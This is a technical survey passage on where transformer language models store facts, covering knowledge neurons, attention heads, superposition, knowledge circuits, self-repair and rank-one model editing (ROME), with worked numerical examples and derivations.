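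In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used the key-value account to search for particular facts. A neuron here is one key-value pair, and its activation is the response f(x · k_i). They studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank.

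To score a neuron, they raise its activation from zero to its normal value w and add up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation. The integral equals P(w) − P(0), the answer's probability with the neuron working normally minus its probability with the neuron set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. They keep the neurons that score at least a fifth of the highest score, repeat the process for several differently worded prompts about the same fact, and retain only the neurons found for most of the prompts. This last step is meant to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words.

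An average of 4.13 neurons per fact met the sharing threshold. This average is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores a fact, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to respond to the relation "capital of" in general rather than to Ireland in particular.

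Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Zeroing neurons picked only for their high activation lowered the probability by just 1.5%. But the method partly guarantees the larger fall, because the score used to pick knowledge neurons estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. The fall is also modest, since BERT still gives the right answer about 70% of its former probability without the neurons that supposedly express the fact.

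The inputs that activate the neurons are more informative. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web and hid one word in each. When the sentence contained the subject, the average activation was 0.485 if the hidden word was the answer and 0.019 if it was a random word. This comparison can't distinguish a neuron that responds to the fact from one that responds whenever BERT is about to produce the answer. Their examples are slightly stronger evidence that the neurons respond to the fact. For Ireland, the strongest activations came from sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, and the weakest from sentences that mention both places without saying so.

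Dai and colleagues measured these neurons at the blank and found most of them in the top layers. Attention may already have brought the answer there from another position before those layers, in which case the neurons would only strengthen it.

### Facts or word associations

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same procedure to grammar. It used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", hiding the word "those", which has to agree with the plural noun. The procedure identified one neuron in BERT for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". It identified another for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Setting this second neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which were not used in the search.

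These neurons were in the same top layers as the factual ones, and the procedure identified them about as clearly. But their effects did not match the rules of grammar exactly. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often before plural nouns but is also correct before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Suppression changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of sentences. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which reflect how often words occur together, and that these do not amount to knowledge. When they repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on grammatical sentences, they could not tell the early and late sites apart, and many factual prompts didn't show the two sites either.

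The paper by Dai and colleagues contains a partial answer. Their filter removes whatever varies between prompts, and all the prompts for "those horses" share a plural, so a plural neuron should pass the filter. Finding such a neuron does not show that the neurons for Dublin are of the same kind. The sentences that least activated the Ireland neurons contained both names, which is evidence against simple co-occurrence as the explanation, though only from a few examples.

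The objection also does little to weaken claims about location. If an MLP's weights link "Space Needle" with "Seattle", the link is in the MLP whether one calls it a fact or a word association. The objection does more to weaken the idea that a handful of neurons holds each fact. Researchers still use the scoring method. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find neurons for knowledge about social bias.

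In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) makes a stronger case against knowledge neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. Balogh scored the neurons on 20 prompts with answers as different as Paris and Jupiter, and eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, whereas removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. In a separate test on 160 prompts, the contributions of the layer's less specialised neurons put the right word in the top ten only 11% of the time, and did best on fixed phrases such as "300,000 km per second". Balogh concludes that this MLP adjusts predictions that attention has already supplied.

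That is plausible for a final layer, whose main remaining role is to correct the prediction. But the test is small, and taking the top 20 neurons for one prompt is a looser standard than keeping about four neurons that several prompts share. The test also provides little evidence about the early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, where the tracing experiments found the strongest effects.

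*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks at the last token of the name and finds much more selective neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, some MLP neurons respond to a single person or place, and suppressing them makes the model lose its knowledge of that entity in particular. Activating one such "entity cell" is often enough to make the model recall facts about its entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested. The clearest entity cells come from one of Qwen2.5's MLPs, even though early attention had looked unusually important for recall in Qwen2.5.

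But suppressing an entity cell can't show whether the cell stores the facts or only identifies the entity for later layers. The same uncertainty applies to the early MLPs in the tracing experiments.

### Heads that map a subject to an attribute

The most direct evidence about attention comes from the 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, in which attention layers extracted the answer at the last position about twice as often as MLPs did. In GPT-J, at least one attention layer extracted the answer in 76.7% of prompts, and at least one MLP did so in 41.0%. The gap in GPT-2 XL was similar.

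Extraction depends on the enriched subject vectors. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered attention's extraction rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2% to 30.2%. Restricting attention to early-layer versions of the subject's vectors, from before the MLPs had added most of their information, lowered the rate by up to 50%.

To test whether heads also contribute something of their own, Geva and colleagues inspected G. For each extraction, they took every token in the subject's name, listed the ten tokens that a head promotes most when given that token, and checked whether the answer was on the list. They found a match in at least one head for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Random rankings would produce a match about 1.5% of the time for a three-token name and the 25 heads of one layer. The matches in GPT-2 XL came from 150 of its 1,200 heads, mostly in layers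 24 to 45.

A head with such a mapping does more than copy. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL has "Apple" and "Macintosh" among the top tokens in its row of G for "iPod". If the head only copied, the top token in that row would be "iPod" itself. No MLP can have supplied "Apple", because the calculation uses only the embedding of "iPod", the head's own matrices and the unembedding. Some of the link could come from the embeddings, since related words often have similar ones. Repeating the calculation with the identity matrix in place of W_O W_V would show how much the head adds.

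Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer for at least 10% of prompts. Geva and colleagues call these heads "knowledge hubs" because their strongest mappings include hundreds of pairs such as Helsinki and Finnish, Korean and Seoul, or Chicago and Illinois.

The objection that Niu and colleagues raise about MLPs also applies here. For Philippus van Limborch, the mapping runs from "van" to "Amsterdam", and one of the hubs links "Sven" with "Swedish". These are reasonable guesses from a name and contain no information about the individual. The entry linking Chicago and Illinois is harder to dismiss. If the model needs that entry in the head's weights to answer a question about Chicago, then attention stores a fact and the strict claim is false. G shows only that the entry exists. Testing whether the model uses it would require removing that entry alone from W_O W_V and asking the question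 again.

### One score for both kinds of layer

Knowledge neurons exist only in MLPs by definition, so a search for them can't reveal anything in attention. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid this by splitting heads into neurons as well:

W_O W_V x = Σ_k (a_k · x) b_k

Here a_k is a row of W_V and b_k is the matching column of W_O. This has the same form as the MLP's sum of keys and values, without the nonlinearity. They score any vector v that a neuron adds at the last position by how much it raises the log probability of the right answer:

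score(v) = log p(answer | h + v) − log p(answer | h)

where h is the residual stream before the addition. They applied this to GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B, using trivia questions with six types of answer. For Llama-7B, adding up the scores of all neurons in each kind of layer gives these totals:

| Type of answer | Attention neurons | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Capital | 5.5 | 5.1 |
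| Country | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Number | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Month | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Attention contributes more for four of the six answer types, although Llama-7B has about twice as many MLP weights as attention weights. Individual heads also specialise. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one answer type cut the probability of the right answer by 53% in GPT-2 Large and 48% in Llama-7B, but by less than 10% for unrelated types. Zeroing 200 attention neurons and 100 MLP neurons, chosen separately for each question, cut the probability by more than 99%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

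Yu and Ananiadou conclude that both kinds of layer store knowledge. Their results don't quite establish this, because the score fully credits attention for anything it brings to the last position, including what MLPs wrote at the subject. A head that specialises in countries might only be moving information about them that MLPs produced. A second experiment is consistent with this possibility. Yu and Ananiadou searched the lower and middle layers for MLP neurons whose outputs activate the important attention neurons, and zeroed 1,000 of them per question. The probability of the right answer fell by about 95% in both models.

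When projected onto the vocabulary, most of these earlier MLP neurons looked meaningless, while most of the neurons that directly promote the answer were readable. Vocabulary projection would therefore have missed many of the MLP neurons that the answers depended on.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports that the location of influential neurons differs between models. In two Gemma models, they are slightly more common in the middle MLPs. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, they are spread across all layers, in the MLPs and the query and key weights but not the value weights. Query and key weights determine where a head reads, so the Qwen3 result is closer to the idea that attention moves information. But the tasks involved reasoning about long legal texts, which probably depends less on recalled facts than naming a capital does.

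### How heads and MLPs change during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs of OLMo-7B, an open model, through 40 snapshots of its training. They used 160 facts, including the location of the Space Needle. For each snapshot, they traced backwards from the output and kept only the heads and MLPs whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted these components by how widely they contributed: to text in general, to subjects and answers, to the answers for one relation, or to the answer for a single fact.

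OLMo reached 80% accuracy on location questions after about 104 billion tokens of training, but needed about 293 billion for questions about authors, film directors and chief executives. Across the training snapshots, the number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423. The number of general heads rose from 94 to 233, and the number of heads specific to a single answer rose from 11 to 99.

The answer-specific heads were also the least stable. From one snapshot to the next, 48% of them kept their role and 29% became inactive, while 95% of general heads stayed general. If the heads specific to a fact keep changing while the model still answers correctly, no single head is likely to be the fact's only store. Hakimi and colleagues also compared the last snapshot with the finished model. Of the heads that were answer-specific in at least one of the two, only a fifth were answer-specific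 in both, but about two thirds of training happened between those two points.

All 32 MLPs contributed throughout, most of them in a general role. Several shifted towards particular relations around when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that MLPs may provide stable support while heads adapt, but they warn that their method favours this result. They set the threshold at 0.9 for MLPs and 0.1 for heads. They also treated each MLP as one unit, so many of its thousands of neurons could have changed roles while the layer still counted as general.

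## How widely one fact is spread

How many components hold a fact is a separate question from whether they are in attention or MLP layers. A fact could be spread over thousands of neurons and still lie entirely in MLP weights, or it could sit in a single attention head. But the spread affects the evidence about which layers hold the fact, because the more widely a fact is spread, the less researchers can learn by removing one component at a time.

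### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out completely how a language model looks up one kind of fact. They tested Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. All the athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50% for each of them. The team then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and checked how often its answer was still correct.

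They started with the last step, in which the model reads the sport from the last token of the athlete's name at the end of the prompt. One attention head in layer 16 does much of this reading. They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this head's value-output matrices multiplied by the unembedding, which gives one score for each sport. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

Early attention was also simple. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their average values did little damage, so the heads that matter for the lookup are in layers 0 and 1. These heads bring the first name to the position of the surname. For two-token names, the result is close to a plain sum:

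x = E_first(Michael) + E_last(Jordan)

E_first and E_last are fixed tables with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The sport is hard to read from x, but the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn x into a vector from which a linear calculation can recover it. This reduced model, with five MLPs and no attention between them, was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The study also helps show whether early MLPs supply a fact or only identify the subject for later weights, which tracing left open. The team trained a linear classifier to predict the sport from the vectors of 80% of the athletes and tested it on the other 20%. By layer 6, it did well on these unseen athletes. It could not have memorised their sports, so the vectors must already have contained the sport in a form common to many athletes. In this case, early attention joins the name and the MLPs supply the fact, as the strict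 claim says. But the evidence covers only one relation, with three possible answers, in one model.

### Why the lookup resisted explanation

The team next tried to explain how the five MLPs find the sport. A linear calculation on x cannot do it. For any linear score s,

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

If s is high for the two real basketball players, it must also be high for at least one of the invented names. The model therefore has to respond to the combination of first name and surname. A single neuron can do this by computing ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1), which is 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise.

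The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each recognise full names in this way and output everything the model knows about the person. Two experiments by the Google DeepMind team count against it. Blocking the paths between the MLPs lowered performance, so later MLPs depend on what earlier ones compute. The team also measured how much each neuron mattered for each of nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. Neurons that mattered for one fact mostly did not matter for the others. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year he was drafted and the year he played in the Olympics. This is hard to reconcile with Beckmann and Queloz's description of the Golden Gate Bridge, in which one active direction brings out all the facts at once.

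A second hypothesis was that the earlier MLPs scramble each name into a distinctive code, without using any knowledge of athletes, and the later MLPs use that code to look up the sport. If so, the sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins, but it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The team thought a weaker version of the hypothesis might be true but found it very hard to test.

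The team did find one neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss (prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". According to the post, the team "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal.

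### Superposition

The suspected reason for this failure is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Each feature is a pattern over many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other features.

For example, suppose a model has two dimensions and has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the directions spaced 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the right feature. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both signals are half as strong. If all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as facts about particular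 people, since most text mentions very few of those people.

If the MLPs store athletes in this way, no single neuron represents Michael Jordan, and removing one neuron would slightly weaken many facts without deleting any of them. The athlete study does not prove that MLPs store athletes this way, because a lookup could also be hard to interpret if it takes several complicated steps.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested how well models recall scholarly references, provides some indirect support for superposition. Recall rose with model size and with how often a topic appears in training data, and a curve based on these two quantities explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. The researchers derived the curve from the idea that superposed facts interfere with one another and that rarer facts give weaker signals. But any store of limited size might favour common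 facts, so the fit is weak evidence for superposition in particular.

The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B seem to be evidence against facts being widely spread, since each cell is a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports that 131 of 200 candidate cells passed the suppression test. In another test, the researchers replaced a name with "X" and activated the matching cell. For questions the model could already answer, the right answer was among its top five tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's cell.

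Facts could still be widely spread despite these results, because a cell may only identify the person or place, and many later neurons may then supply the facts. The cells are also not perfectly selective. The same cell passed the suppression test for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid.

### Adding up partial answers

Several components also contribute at the last token of the prompt. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examined this stage, again mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They used vocabulary projection to measure each component's direct contribution to the score, or logit, of every possible answer. An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so they could also measure separately what came from the subject and what came from the words expressing the relation.

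They found four sources of support for the right answer:

- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes, sometimes whatever the question is. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers to it. For a question about a capital, they promote a range of cities, whichever country the prompt names.
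- Mixed heads read from both and promote both sorts of word.
- MLPs at the last token promote many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

The following made-up numbers for the Space Needle prompt show how these can combine. The tower opened in 1962, so "1962" stands for an attribute of the subject that does not answer the question. "Chicago" stands for a city unrelated to the subject.

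| Component | Seattle | 1962 | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| MLPs at the last token | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

If these were the only three candidates, each row alone would give Seattle at most 48%, and three of the four rows would rank another answer higher. Together the rows give Seattle 84%, because it is the only candidate that every row supports.

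This affects how researchers should measure the effect of a knockout. Without the relation heads, the sums would be 4.5, 3.0 and 2.2. Seattle's probability would fall to 76%, but Seattle would still be the top answer, so a test that only counted right answers would show no effect. The Google DeepMind team made the same point about their own experiments and preferred measures based on probabilities.

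As with Yu and Ananiadou's scores, a head's contribution here includes whatever the MLPs wrote earlier at "Needle". The four-way division therefore does not show how much of the fact each component stores.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, also looked for combinations of components. They treated GPT-2 Medium as a network of heads and MLPs joined by edges, where an edge is the contribution of one component to another's input. They set each edge to zero in turn and scored it by the change in the log probability of the right answer:

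S(edge) = log p(answer) − log p(answer without the edge)

If the score was below a threshold, they deleted the edge permanently. The remaining edges formed the "knowledge circuit" for one type of fact, such as the official languages of countries. The circuits contained both heads and MLPs, spread over many layers. For "The official language of France is", "French" became the top-ranked token after the MLP in layer 17. That MLP received input from one head that reads the relation and another that moves information from the subject.

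The circuits contained less than 10% of the original network and kept over 70% of its performance on the facts used to build them. For those facts, the full model had the right answer in its top ten 98% of the time on average. On other facts of the same types, the circuits placed the right answer in the top ten 47% of the time on average, against 44% for the full model, but the results varied widely by type. For the languages of countries, the rate was 16% for the full model and 75% for the circuit, while for the colours of the insides of fruit it was 93% for the full model and 13% for the circuit. A circuit that does so much better or worse than the full model probably does not accurately show how the model normally recalls those facts.

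### Different questions, different neurons

The components involved can also change with the wording of a question. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for knowledge neurons separately for several wordings of each fact, then calculated what share of all the neurons found for a fact appeared for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three search methods. The figure was 55% for LLaMA2-7B and 42% for GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the overlap was low even for the facts that passed. In LLaMA3-8B, fewer than a fifth of the neurons found for those facts appeared for more than one wording.

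The group next erased the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording but 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score on the others to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues call their alternative view "query localization" because the neurons they found are tied more to a query than to a fact.

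If two questions differ only after the subject's name, the model computes the same vectors at the name, so that part of recall can't depend on the difference in wording. Any difference in which neurons matter must come from later positions, or from how those positions use the subject's vectors. The fact could still be stored in one place at the subject, with different neurons helping to express it afterwards.

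Chen and colleagues also found that weakening strong attention scores made the relevant neurons less active but hardly affected neurons for other wordings. They conclude that attention selects neurons and does not store facts. The experiment shows that attention selects neurons, but not that it stores no facts, because it did not change the value-output matrices, where a head would store them.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found a similar separation between types of task. They asked for the same facts in several formats, including open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and heads that met three conditions. Removing the set had to damage performance on that combination, restoring its activations in a run with the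 subject hidden had to bring the answer back, and neither step could much affect other facts or formats.

They found such sets in all four models they tested. For questions about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on its own format and by no more than 8% elsewhere. The search prevented sets for different formats of the same fact from overlapping. When the researchers repeated it without that restriction, the sets still shared only about 5% of their neurons and less than 1% of their heads. These sets differ from spare copies of a fact, since removing one copy should do little harm if any other could serve every format.

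The search encouraged some of this separation because it penalised sets that affected other formats. It could therefore miss a store common to all formats that exists alongside the specific components. For the same reason, it would tend to pass over attention heads that serve many facts, even if they hold part of the fact in question. In Gemma-2-9B, the search selected only MLP neurons when sets were allowed to overlap, but this bias makes that result weaker evidence for the MLP account than it looks.

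In a second experiment, which did not depend on the search, Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through training and recorded when it could first give each fact in each format. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could give in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. That prediction failed in 48% of the cases they could test, and in 50% for a model with 32 billion weights.

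### Self-repair

Knockouts are harder to interpret if the rest of the model reacts to them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind with 7 billion weights. They measured each layer's importance at the last token in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's leading answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with what it produced on other prompts.

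For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, when the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and partly compensated. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training, so it had not been trained to work with parts missing.

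Suppose the subject heads in the Space Needle example add 2.0 to Seattle's score. If researchers remove them and a later head adds 1.2 more than it did before, the score falls by only 0.8. The knockout would then credit the subject heads with less than half of what they normally contribute:

measured loss = direct contribution − compensation = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. For many heads in later layers, other parts of the model partly made up for the removal, though it usually still had a small, noticeable effect.

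Comparing attention knockouts with MLP knockouts is therefore fair only if the model compensates equally for both. McGrath and colleagues' clearest examples of compensation involve attention layers. If the model compensates more for attention knockouts, knockouts at the last token will make attention look less important than it is.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found alternative routes at the subject's own position. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the route that the model normally seems to use had about six steps on average, counting the embedding, and the alternative had about nine. In roughly a third of prompts, they could also join the early steps of one route to the later steps of the other and still get the right answer, so the two routes are not always separate, complete copies of the fact.

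They also tested whether the vector at the end of the normal route was enough by itself. They gave it to all later layers, while earlier layers processed a different person or place. LLaMA failed on 45% of facts and Qwen3 8B on 56%. For those facts, later positions apparently also need information from the subject's earlier vectors. The usual three-step account, in which the last token reads one enriched vector, leaves this out.

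### What transcoder graphs leave out

One response to superposition is to replace neurons with units that are easier to read. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP, using a large number of features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers can put transcoders in place of a model's MLPs and draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt lead to the answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the link from a source s to a target t as

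A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is how active the source is, and w(s → t) combines all the paths from the source to the target. To make these paths linear, researchers fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The links then omit any effect a feature has on where the heads read, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, describes the same limitation and says earlier work on language models shares it.

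The graph shows the MLPs' contributions as features that researchers can label, but attention's contributions are hidden in the links between features, which include the value-output matrices. If an MLP supplied "Seattle" at "Needle", the graph could show a feature for Seattle there. But if a head's value-output matrices turned "Space Needle" into "Seattle", the graph would show only a link from a Space Needle feature to the answer, just as it would if the head had copied information already present. These graphs therefore make facts in MLPs much easier to see than facts in attention.

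*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) identifies which heads carry each link. In ordinary GPT-2, many heads carry a link together. A version trained to use sparser attention needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the links' total strength. This narrows the search, but researchers would still have to examine those heads' value-output matrices to tell whether they copy the fact or supply it.

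## Editing a fact by changing weights

To test their hypothesis that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, Meng and colleagues also changed a model's weights, which tracing and circuit studies leave unchanged. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), edits one matrix in one MLP so that the model, for example, places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Many later locate-then-edit methods build on ROME.

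### How ROME computes the change

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as an associative memory. The key k is the full list of neuron activations that enters the matrix (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. This differs slightly from the earlier picture, in which each neuron had its own key.

Suppose W already stores a set of keys K with values V, one pair per column, as accurately as a single matrix can. It then minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖², which means that

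W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ must return the new value v for the key k, with as little error as possible on the old pairs. Meng and colleagues add the constraint Ŵk = v with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and set the derivative of ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk − v) to zero:

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W) C = Λ kᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this becomes

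Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into Ŵk = v and solving for Λ gives

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value W currently returns. The denominator is a single number that scales this difference. The change is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it has rank one. In GPT-2 XL, 8,000 numbers describe the change, but it can alter all 10.2 million entries of the matrix.

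To see how the edit affects other keys, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C be diagonal with entries 2 and 1. We want the key k = (1, 0) to return v = (0, 1).

- C⁻¹k = (0.5, 0), and its dot product with k is 0.5.
- v − Wk = (−1, 1), so Λ = (−2, 2).
- Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- Ŵ therefore has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it has no overlap with the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the edited key, so its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Editing a fact about the Space Needle could similarly change what the matrix returns for other subjects with similar activations.

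The matrix C reduces this damage for keys that the model uses often. It had no effect in the example because it was diagonal and k lay along one axis. If the stored keys were (1, 0) and (1, 1), C would have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the same edit would produce a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). That matrix still returns (1, 1) for the key (1, 1), even though this key overlaps with k. But it now returns (1, 0) for (0, 1), which was not a stored key.

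Nobody has a list of the keys and values in a trained matrix, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on Wikipedia text. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ROME's goal as preserving the current outputs, WK. Under that reading, V equals WK by definition, so the derivation holds for any matrix, whether or not it stores facts. The formula's success therefore can't be evidence that W was organised as a memory before the edit.

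The editor still has to choose k and v. For k, Meng and colleagues run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, and average the activations at the last subject token. For v, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. The search uses no information about which weights supplied "Seattle".

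### ROME's results

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, with paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects. If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, a neighbouring subject would be another Seattle landmark, which should stay in Seattle. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, the original answer has to remain the more probable of the two. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 edits made one at a time:

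| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changed neighbouring facts too or failed on paraphrased prompts, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Editing the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues identified hardly changed the model's answers, which is further evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons holds each fact.

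Some ROME edits also affected text that didn't just paraphrase the edited fact. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. In a comparison of 50 edits, volunteers picked ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact 1.8 times as often as they picked text from constrained fine-tuning, though they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

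Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest MLP effect. They took this agreement as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues made one edit to attention, fine-tuning the query, key and value weights of every head in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL and allowing each weight to change by at most 0.001. The edited model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it is. They concluded that late attention governs which word comes next, and that the MLPs hold the fact.

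This comparison changes too many things at once. The attention edit used constrained fine-tuning, which also generalised poorly on an MLP (48.7% on paraphrases). That edit targeted a late layer, where attention at the end of the prompt reads from the subject, and left out the output matrix W_O, which helps determine what a head writes. Editing an early attention layer with ROME's formula would have been a fairer comparison.

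### Edits work where tracing finds little

The agreement between tracing and editing holds only on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, tested whether it also holds for individual facts. If tracing shows that GPT-J recalls one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one, they restored the MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability returned. Many facts had their largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successors usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact with ROME in nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success as

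rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures overstate the case a little. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so scores in the other layers varied too little for tracing to explain much. Success varied more on paraphrases, which makes those results more informative. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in paraphrase success, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Results for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers were similar to those for the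 full set.

Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to what tracing measures. Tracing helped most, though still very little, when the task was to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject's name. It didn't help choose where ROME should erase a fact. Layer choice alone explained 85.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained less than a tenth of a percentage point more.

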